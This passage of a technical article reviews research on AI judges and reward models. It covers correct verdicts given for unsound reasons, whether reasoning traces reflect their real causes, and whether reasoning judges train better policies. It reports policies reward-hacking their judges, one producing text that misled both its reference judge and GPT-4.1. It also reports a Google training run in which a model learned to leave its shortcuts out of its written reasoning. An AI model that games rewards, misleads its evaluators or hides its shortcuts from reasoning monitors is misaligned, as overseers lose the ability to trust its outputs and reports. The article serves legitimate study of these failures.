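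Wang, Liu and colleagues call a correct verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". This term usually means a model pretends to share its developers' goals, and nothing in the experiment suggests that o3-mini was pretending. It may have overlooked the character limit.

### Why bad reasoning often reaches the right verdict

Suppose a judge finds a sound reason in 60% of comparisons, always gets those right, and guesses in the rest. It will guess correctly half the time, so its accuracy is 80%. A quarter of its correct verdicts will have no sound reason behind them. More generally, a judge like this with accuracy *a* has unsound reasons for a share

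(1 − a) / a

of its correct verdicts.

This problem rarely arises in mathematics. If an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. If a model solves 60% of such problems and guesses the rest, fewer than one in a thousand of its correct answers would rest on unsound reasoning. Rewarding only the final result therefore works better for training a model to solve mathematics problems than for training a judge.

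Wang, Wang and colleagues tested how often models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. On 500 mathematics problems, this almost never happened. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, they checked whether each judge's critique matched the one written by people. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

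Guessing explains most of this for the stronger models. The formula gives 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an accuracy of 82.1% on HelpSteer3, and 24% for Claude, which had 80.4%. The measured rates are higher, as we would expect if the judges also rely on cues such as length or layout, which often correlate with the better answer but don't make it better.

### Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons

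In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a correct verdict with unsound reasons "spurious correctness". In one of their examples, a user froze during a presentation and feels terrible. Answer A sympathises and gives practical advice in a bulleted list, while answer B lectures the user on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. The judge correctly chooses A, but its reason is that A's list is easy to scan.

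For each comparison, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation. For HelpSteer3, it combined the comments of several human reviewers. Two other test sets had labels without comments, so Gemini received the label and worked out an explanation. Gemini then picked out the decisive points in each reference explanation and checked whether the judge had found them. The table gives some of the HelpSteer3 results.

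| Judge | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| RM-R1, 32B | 75.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

The judges' accuracy varies by only 4 points, but their rate of mismatched reasons varies tenfold. Gemini 3 Pro's rate can't be compared fairly with the others, because the model wrote the reference explanations and graded the matches. RRM-32B, the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, learned through rewards for correct verdicts. At its accuracy, guessing would account for a mismatch rate of only about 34%, so it must often reach the right verdict in some way that the reference explanations don't cover.

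GPT-5's rate with reasoning is much lower than the 32% that guessing would give, probably because many of its errors are reasoned disagreements with debatable labels rather than guesses.

Lai and colleagues conclude that models have fewer mismatches when they reason at length. This holds for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose mismatch rate on HelpSteer3 rose from 24.9% to 29.5% with extended reasoning.

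The rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues found mismatched reasons in 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, less than half the rate that Wang, Wang and colleagues found for the same model. The two teams used different reference explanations and graders. Comparing judges within one study is therefore safer than relying on any single rate.

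### Whether the reasons produced the verdict

A judge can give the same reasons as a human expert and still have chosen the answer for a different reason. Testing for this requires an experiment that changes a possible cause of the choice and keeps everything relevant to the answer's quality the same.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports such experiments on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, the judges compared two paraphrases of the same summary, both written by the same language model. The researchers added labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older summarising method. Depending on the condition, the summaries had no labels, the intended labels, swapped labels, or credible-looking badges that carried no information. Since the summaries had the same content, the labels and badges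 should not have affected the verdict of a judge that used only the text.

The judges worked from three prompts. The first asked for a verdict and a short explanation. The second added four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third required the judge to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the text, before giving any scores or verdict, and to base its scores only on those notes.

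The clearest effect appeared when the judges first saw swapped labels and then the true ones. With the simple prompt, the five judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases, and the list of criteria made little difference. Judges that had first written notes changed their verdicts in only 5 to 22% of cases. Correcting the labels did not change the summaries, so their quality does not explain the new verdicts. However, telling a model that its information was wrong may itself prompt it to change its verdict.

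The results without this correction are harder to interpret. With the simple prompt, all the net movement in verdicts was in the direction the true labels favoured, but with swapped labels, verdicts barely moved towards the favoured summary. A judge that followed labels should have followed the swapped ones too. The measure is also a fraction of the movement that occurred, so it can reach its maximum even if very few verdicts changed.

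In another test, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. This raised its chance of winning by 4 to 11 points with the simple prompt, 9 to 14 with the criteria, and at most 2 when the judge wrote notes first. With the criteria, 48 to 70% of explanations used language that fitted the padding, compared with 15 to 26% with the notes. Criteria such as completeness may have let the judges describe extra length as a strength.

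Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, with a drift of 0.75 to 0.81. On their scale, 0.5 means two texts are unrelated and 1 means they are opposites. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries are unlikely to be that different, so the figure probably measures something else, such as the share of explanations that changed noticeably.

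These experiments are better evidence about explanations than about reasoning traces. The first two prompts require the verdict before the explanation. A model writes its tokens in order, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot have produced it. Only the notes came before the verdict, and the judges that wrote them were the hardest to sway. Part of their advantage comes from declaring ties. Without labels, they declared 82 to 94% of the equivalent summaries equal, while judges with the simple prompt almost never did.

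The study by Tapwal and colleagues shows that an irrelevant cue can change a judge's verdict, but it covers only small models and only summaries, and it gives no confidence intervals. The researchers measured how closely the explanations matched a cue, but not how often the judges named it as their reason.

### When a trace leaves out a cause

Researchers have tested whether a language model's written reasoning mentions hints that affect its answers. A typical test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor. If it doesn't, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

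Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this test with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint that had changed the answer. When the hint was in metadata or in a pattern of black squares that marked the correct options, nearly all the traces omitted it.

Zaman and Srivastava dispute the usual conclusion that a trace is unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. They argue that a trace is a short account of a very large computation, so it has to leave things out, and an omission may make it incomplete without making it false. They also tested whether the supposedly unfaithful traces still affected the answers. In one test, they replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In those cases, the text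 affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

They also sampled many traces for each question. A model that leaves out the hint only to be brief should mention it in some of the samples. Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor's hint at least once in 16 traces for nearly 90% of questions, while the two Llama models did so for less than 50%. With the metadata and the black squares, sampling more traces made almost no difference for these three models, so brevity does not explain those omissions.

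A third test separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives question *x* and trace *c*. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h a trace the model wrote after seeing it. Then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Adding the hint while keeping the old trace gives the direct effect, and inserting the new trace without the hint gives the indirect effect. If the hinted answer has a probability of 0.20 at first, 0.45 with the hint and the old trace, and 0.40 with the new trace alone, the direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.20. With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions, although the traces did not mention the hint.

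A judge could work in the same way. Padding in an answer might lead the judge to write about its merits, and those written merits might then lead to the verdict. Once a judge has written its conclusion in prose, the verdict token usually repeats it, so the trace causes the verdict in a narrow sense. But the trace would not show that padding had led the judge to write about those merits.

Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that an omission alone doesn't make a trace a fabrication, but the distinction matters less to someone checking a judge for bias. If length affects the verdicts and the trace never mentions it, a reader won't learn about the bias from the trace, whether the trace is considered incomplete or unfaithful. Repeated sampling is of limited help because a reader usually sees only one trace. The experiments used question answering, so these effects may differ in size for judges.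 The model that checked for mentions of the hint was often wrong, but the ellipsis and unlearning results held when the researchers kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

A developer with access to a judge's internals can find useful information that its verdict leaves out. In *Auditing the Judge*, researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a judge's internal activations just before it said whether a mathematics answer was correct. When only 5% of the answers could be reviewed, using the probe caught more of the errors than using the probability of the judge's verdict token. This held in all six combinations of model and test set, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. The probe needs labelled answers, worked less well on a different test set, and cannot give a reader reasons.

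### Rewarding good reasons

When training rewards only correct verdicts, a judge gets no additional reward for sound reasons. Ye and colleagues reported in 2024 that their judge's rationales became more correct as its verdicts became more accurate, but the 2026 studies show that rationale quality does not always follow verdict accuracy. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge only on verdicts, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of its stated reasons. Checking evidence took extra work and did little to raise the reward, so the judge relied more on vague remarks.

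Their remedy is to multiply two rewards:

R = R_rationale × R_outcome

R_outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_rationale measures how many of the human reasons the judge found and how high it placed them in its list. At each matching reason, the system calculates the share of reasons so far that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons.

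For example, suppose there are four human reasons, and the first, third and fourth items on the judge's list each match a different one. The shares are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the reward is about 0.60 if the verdict is correct. If the matches come third, fourth and fifth, the reward falls to 0.36. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0, however good the reasons are.

The table shows the results for two Qwen3 judges, first with rewards for verdicts only and then with the combined reward.

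| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.6 / 86.7 | 70.0 / 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9 / 87.1 | 75.7 / 82.0 |

Rationale consistency rose to 0.37 on HelpSteer3. On creative writing it reached 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the untrained model and 0.17 after training on verdicts alone.

Training with the better judge also produced a better policy. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested both policies on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult requests from users. On creative writing, the policy trained with the judge that had learned from reasons scored 69.1%, and the other policy scored 62.0%. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. The researchers suggest that creative requests often contain requirements, such as word limits, that a careless judge doesn't check.

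R-Align uses a stricter rule. The judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and its reasons cover the decisive points in the reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. With Qwen3-14B, training on verdicts alone raised the rate of mismatched reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, while R-Align lowered it to 29.2%. R-Align was also slightly more accurate, 76.3% against 75.5%.

Lai and colleagues then trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each judge and averaged its scores on eight tests.

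| Judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The policy scored 53.9 before training. Teaching the judge only to give more correct verdicts therefore barely improved the policy. Rewarding the judge's reasons as well added about 2 points. The gains were uneven, and on a test of following precise instructions, the score of the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter R-Align judge fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

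Lai and colleagues also argue that sound reasons predict a judge's usefulness much better than accuracy does. On HelpSteer3, the share of comparisons with both a correct verdict and matching reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with the policy's final score, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. But for the six judges in the table, the correlations are about 0.90 and 0.81, so most of the difference seems to come from RRM-32B. This judge was about as accurate as Qwen3-14B, but the quality of the policy it trained collapsed while the policy's rewards kept rising. This is a serious warning about relying on accuracy, but one case doesn't establish how well either measure predicts results in general.

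All these methods need reference reasons, which are expensive to collect from people. Models grade critiques poorly without these references. On 49 critiques that Wang, Wang and colleagues had checked by hand, GPT-5-mini judged quality correctly 49% of the time when it graded the critiques directly, and 86% of the time when it compared their main points with those of a human critique.

They therefore trained a second model on comparisons with human critiques and used it to estimate the quality of the judge's critiques on comparisons without them. They kept updating this model during training because its estimates got worse as the judge's writing changed. A correct verdict always earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus for a good critique. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the method raised average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%,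 which does not match the individual scores. Each training step took 26% longer.

The policy trained with this judge won 52.3% of its comparisons with the policy trained with the verdict-only judge, lost 39.4% and tied the rest. These figures are averages over four other models that compared the answers, and the lead ranged from 5 to 23 points depending on the model. The winning policy wrote shorter answers, so its lead does not come from length.

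### The risk of grading what a judge writes

A reward for good reasons can change what a judge writes without changing how it decides. Google saw a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

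*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The model's reasoning omitted 11.2% of the shortcuts it took at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

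A reward for good reasons creates some of the same pressure. If a judge prefers an answer because of its bulleted list and writes that as its reason, R-Align gives it no reward, even when the verdict is correct. The judge can earn the reward by learning to ignore the list, or by still choosing the answer for its list but writing a better reason. Either change could explain why one-sided praise fell from 62.0% of reasons to 0.05% in the judge trained by Wang, Liu and colleagues.

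Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict does not show that the reasons led to the verdict, because each is scored separately. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, their judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted them.

However, the model in Google's run could avoid the penalty by leaving something out, whereas a judge has to add something specific and correct to earn its reward, such as the fact that an advertisement exceeds 100 characters. It usually can't do that without checking. The gains in accuracy also suggest that training changed more than the judges' prose. A judge that had only learned to hide its reliance on style would not have improved on RM-Bench, which includes many comparisons where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, but both Qwen3 judges did better on it after learning from reasons.

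If a developer rewards good reasons, better-looking traces are therefore not proof that a bias has gone. A more direct test is to pad an answer or change its formatting without changing its content, and count how often the verdict changes. It may also help to grade only part of the text. Wang, Wang and colleagues compare the judge's final critique with the human one and do not grade the longer reasoning before it. The judge then has no direct incentive to hide its reasons in the ungraded text, although training on the critique could still affect that reasoning.

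## Whether judges that reason train better models

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a benchmark, but they need one that trains a good policy. Two studies from 2026 compared policies trained with judges that reason and judges that give a verdict directly, and their results seem to conflict. In the study by Meta and Yale, policies trained with reasoning judges earned far higher ratings. In the study by the company SynthLabs, direct verdicts usually produced the higher-rated policy, even though the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed comparisons.

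### Why benchmark accuracy can mislead

A benchmark's comparisons are fixed, but during training the policy keeps writing new answers, with more of whatever the judge rewards, including by mistake. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have a flaw that the judge wrongly rewards. On a benchmark made from those answers, the flaw would barely lower the judge's accuracy. But if each round of training doubles the odds of a flawed answer, more than half the answers will have the flaw after seven rounds, and the judge will be wrong about every flawed one.

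A few errors that follow a pattern can therefore do more damage than many random ones. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success during training, and that reasoning made one judge more accurate by the end of training and another less accurate. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two judges and found that policies exploited the more accurate one in all three runs but the other in only one.

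The judge's accuracy still matters, though. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school mathematics problems, using judges that gave a direct yes or no without seeing the correct answer. Over 150 steps, a 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A larger judge accepted an answer that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were the problem for that policy.

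Across 12 pairings of judge and policy, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Late in training, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 99% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, up from 45% at the start, while a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 47%, up from 16%. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not fully separate the effect of the judge's skill from the effect of its lead over the policy.

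### Which errors do harm

Accuracy counts every error equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show mathematically that some errors are harmless and some even help. In the simplest case they analyse, the policy's internal score for an answer *y* grows at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes *y*, r(y) is the reward for it, and V is the policy's average reward. An answer therefore gains ground quickly if the policy already writes it often and its reward is above average.

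A less accurate judge can make a policy improve faster. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer half the time, an excellent one 1% of the time, and bad ones otherwise. Accurate rewards would be 0.5, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.26. The policy's score for the mediocre answer then grows at a rate of 0.12 and its score for the excellent one at 0.0074, so the policy first learns to write mostly mediocre answers. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average reward falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer's score grows.

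Errors tend to be harmless when they concern answers that the policy almost never writes. In the proof, however, the limit on how common such an answer can be shrinks exponentially with training time, so an error that is harmless in a short run could matter in a long one. The proofs cover only a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a language model. When Shang and colleagues weighted errors by their expected harm, the resulting measures usually predicted the results of real training better than accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

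A less accurate judge can also be more useful for training if it produces fewer tied scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small policies to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria and either rated each criterion from 0 to 10 or marked it true or false. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where the team measured accuracy. Yet training with ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings separated answers that true-or-false verdicts scored the same, which gave group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) more to learn from.

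For the same reason, a judge that stays accurate throughout training may still provide little training signal. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares two rewards on all 25,600 answers that a small policy generated in each run. The better reward tracked the policy's true accuracy about twice as closely as the other. On average, it stayed 4 to 6 points below that accuracy, and there was no sign of reward hacking. But in 57% of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, and neither reward provided much training signal in those groups.

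### Meta and Yale: higher ratings with reasoning judges

In the Meta and Yale study, Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, reasoning at high effort, as the reference judge. It scored answers to general instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team trained Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to give the same scores. The direct-verdict judges learned only the scores, while the reasoning judges first learned both the scores and the reference judge's reasoning traces, then went through reinforcement learning. The team used these judges to train policies from three starting models, and the reference judge rated the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

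Direct-verdict judges led to severe reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually received the maximum reward from their own judge, while their ratings from the reference judge fell. With a larger judge, the reference ratings peaked higher and declined later, but they still fell. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point did not prevent the fall at any of the four strengths the team tried.

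When policies were trained with a reasoning judge of 4 or 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's ratings rose instead, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still declined, though less severely than with a direct-verdict judge of the same size.

The length of the reasoning mattered. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on traces that the reference judge wrote at different levels of effort. Agreement with the reference judge is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

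| Effort | Average trace | Agreement | Policies, as rated by the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 | Stronger, especially from one starting model |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 | Strongest |

Across the whole study, agreement was a poor predictor of policy ratings, although the two rise together in this table. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had lower agreement than the 14-billion-parameter direct-verdict judge (85.9 versus 87.8), yet its policies earned far higher ratings. Giving the larger judge rubrics the reference judge had written for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7, the highest of all, but its policies still ended in reward hacking.

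The source of the reasoning also mattered. The team trained two more reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the reference judge's traces. The 8-billion-parameter judge reached an agreement of 86.0, almost the same as the successful 4-billion-parameter judge. But policies trained with either of the two new judges showed the same reward hacking as policies trained on direct verdicts.

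The high ratings did not reflect better answers. Liu and colleagues read over 100 outputs from one of the top-rated policies and found that it consistently produced text that misled the judges. The reference judge still rated this text highly after the team revised the judge's instructions. The text also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 scored this 8-billion-parameter Llama policy at 89.6%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3.

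The policies had therefore learned to exploit both kinds of judge. Exploits learned from direct-verdict judges scored well with the training judge but poorly with the reference judge, whereas those learned from reasoning judges scored well with both. A smaller experiment with judges that compared answers in pairs had the same result, although the reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of pairs and the direct-verdict judge on 90.0%.

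### SynthLabs: higher ratings with direct verdicts

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used pairs of short stories that people had posted on Reddit for the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which story had more votes, using direct verdicts, and it was correct on 79% of new pairs. They then used this model as the reference judge to relabel about 21,800 other pairs, and trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its labels.

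The direct-verdict judges learned through supervised fine-tuning, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, which rewarded each correct verdict and used no example traces. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating traces from an ordinary Qwen3-32B raised it only to 64.7%. At every size, the reasoning judges matched the reference judge's labels more often than the direct-verdict judges did.

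The team then trained policies with an online form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the team discarded pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the team saved stories from the policy. The reference judge compared these stories, and the results were used to give each policy an Elo rating. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

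The table shows how much higher the policy trained on direct verdicts was rated than the one trained with a reasoning judge, with 95% intervals. The first comparison uses each policy's highest rating, and the second uses the average of its five highest.

| Policy | Judge | Lead at the peak | Lead over the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 (48 to 134) |
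| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 (189 to 343) |

Direct verdicts did better in seven of the eight settings on both measures. The average lead at the peak was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals on each measure lie entirely above zero, but they reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons between stories. Each result comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much repeating the training would change it.

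Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak rating by the end of training, dropping an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for policies trained with judges that gave direct verdicts. In one run where the policy and the reasoning judge both had 4 billion parameters, the reference judge's rating of the policy fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the training judge's rating kept rising. This divergence is the usual sign of reward hacking.

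Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can train a lower-rated policy, even when the judge's format stays the same. They saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps during its training and used the saved versions to train policies. The judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained the higher-rated policy.

The DPO loss suggests how this can happen. Let *m* be the policy's margin for the answer that the reference judge prefers, defined as the amount training has raised that answer's log-probability minus the amount it has raised the other's. A correct verdict gives a loss of −log σ(βm) and a wrong one gives −log σ(−βm). These losses differ by βm, so the effect of a wrong verdict on the update depends on how that pair's margin responds to changes in the policy. Two judges that make equally many errors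 can therefore push the policy in different directions if their errors fall on different pairs. The judges can also contradict themselves on different pairs, and the policy then learns from a different selection of stories. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

Making a direct-verdict judge larger improved the policy's ratings. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, the average of the five best ratings rose from 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. With reasoning judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters, the average was only 1,488 and 1,437, even though these judges generated more tokens.

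A policy could be rated highly and still write repetitive stories. When the policy and the direct-verdict judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line.

The team had a second judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from each policy's peak in two of the settings. Policies trained on direct verdicts won 42 pairs, or 52.5%, with an interval from 41.7% to 63.1%. They won 17 of 40 where the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 where the judges had 14 billion. The leads in the table imply about 60 wins out of 80. The gap suggests that much of the lead depends on which judge rates the stories, but 80 pairs are too few to show which policies the second judge prefers.

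### Why the two studies might disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Meta and Yale | SynthLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judge | gpt-oss-120b, reasons first | Qwen3-32B trained on votes, direct verdicts |
| Training of reasoning judges | Reference judge's traces, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone |
| Training of direct-verdict judges | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning |
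| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Judging | Mostly pointwise, some pairwise | Pairwise, in both orders |
| Policy training | GRPO, eight answers per prompt | Online DPO, two answers per prompt |
| Length of training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Higher-rated policies | With reasoning judges | With direct verdicts, in 7 of 8 settings |

The results conflict less when we consider how the judges were trained. SynthLabs trained its reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and Meta's reasoning judges also failed when trained that way. A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can learn to justify the labels in its training data with reasons that do not hold for new kinds of answers, which Raychev and colleagues suggest as a possible cause of their result. *RightDiff* similarly argues that such a judge learns to predict labels from cues such as length and then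 makes up criteria to justify its choice.

Weak reasoning would explain why SynthLabs' reasoning judges had no advantage, but not why judges that gave direct verdicts did better. The reference judges may explain this, because in each study the most successful judges had the same format as the reference judge that rated the policies. Meta's reference judge reasoned, and the successful judges had learned from its reasoning traces. SynthLabs' reference judge had been trained by supervised fine-tuning to give direct verdicts, as had the smaller judges that did best.

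Similar judges may have the same blind spots. If they do, a policy that learns to exploit one judge will also score well with the other. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this idea, in which judges fall back on the preferences of the models they came from when the policy's stories become unfamiliar. If the reference judge and the direct-verdict judges fall back on similar preferences, part of the measured advantage could come from that similarity.

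Sharing a format cannot be enough by itself, because Meta's judges trained only by reinforcement learning also reasoned, and policies trained with them still got low ratings. The judges would also have to reach their verdicts in similar ways.

This account is a hypothesis that neither study tested, and other differences could matter just as much. Reasoning may help less with stories than with instructions that an answer either follows or does not. Training length may also matter. Meta's policies took 700 to 1,000 steps to reach their fastest gains, and the SynthLabs ratings stop at about 460, although steps in the two studies are not equivalent.

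### Other results from 2026

In a third study, on medical and scientific questions, Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose judges without training them further. For each criterion, the judge gave a critique and then a verdict, a verdict alone, or a verdict and then a critique. The team trained two policies with each of two judges and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade the resulting policies on two tests per subject, for a total of 16 comparisons.

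Across 16 comparisons, writing the critique first trained the better policy in seven, giving only the verdict did so in eight, and one was a tie. The average scores were nearly equal, at 0.346 and 0.350 respectively. These critiques may have been much shorter than the reasoning traces of Meta's high-effort judge. One of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, normally reasons before it answers, so it may have done so even when prompted for only a verdict.

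Giving the verdict before the critique worked best. This order had the highest score, or tied for it, in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and averaged 0.356. A critique written after the verdict cannot have influenced it, so the gain must come from the prompt, perhaps because a judge that expects to explain itself answers differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then follow it, which would explain why this order helped most with the smaller judge. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

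Human ratings of the trained policies are rare in this research. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collected them for stories, and the results favour a reasoning judge. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on a stronger model's traces and then with reinforcement learning. It matched professional screenwriters' preferences 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size. The team then trained one policy with each, using otherwise the same method. People preferred the stories from the policy trained with the reasoning judge, which had a win rate of 62.7%.

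This is better evidence of quality than a rating from another language model, but it does not test reasoning against a direct verdict. The scalar model did little better than guessing, so almost any competent judge might have trained a better policy. The result does suggest that a much more accurate judge trains a better policy, but the smaller differences in accuracy in the SynthLabs study did not lead to better policies.

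### An experiment that could settle the question

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary three things independently: whether the judge reasons or gives direct verdicts, whether it learns by imitation or by reinforcement learning, and whether the reference judge reasons or gives direct verdicts. The smallest such experiment has eight combinations.

Together, the two studies cover five of the eight combinations, if Meta's main reasoning judges count as learning by imitation. Two of the missing combinations use a direct-verdict judge trained by reinforcement learning, and neither team trained a policy with one. The third uses a reasoning judge that learns from example traces while the reference judge gives direct verdicts. Those traces would have to come from another model, because a direct-verdict reference judge doesn't write any.

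If shared blind spots explain the results, changing the reference judge should change which policies score best. But if good reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit, judges trained on sound reasoning traces should do better with either reference judge.

Researchers could do some of this without new training, by having a reasoning judge rate the stories that SynthLabs saved and a direct-verdict judge rate the answers from Meta's policies. Raychev and colleagues also propose comparing their reference judge with the original Qwen3-32B on stories written by people and on stories from early and late in the policy's training. If the two models agreed increasingly as training went on, that would support the idea that the reference judge reverts to its old preferences, though it would not show whether the stories were getting worse.

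A fair comparison should also give both kinds of judge the same compute. With a 900-token prompt, an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes a 982-token trace does about as much arithmetic as a direct-verdict judge with 17 billion parameters. That is not far above the 14 billion of Meta's largest. But if the price per token rises in proportion to size, then at the prices charged for small judges, the cost of the reasoning judge's verdict would buy a direct score from a judge with about 50 billion parameters. That is far larger than any judge either team used to train policies.

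Above all, people need to rate the policies. In Meta's study, two capable judges gave high marks to outputs that the researchers recognised as misleading once they read them. Using a different language model as the reference judge might only change which misleading outputs get high marks. About 200 comparisons are usually enough to detect a 60% win rate for one policy, so human ratings of the finished policies would add little to the cost of training them.
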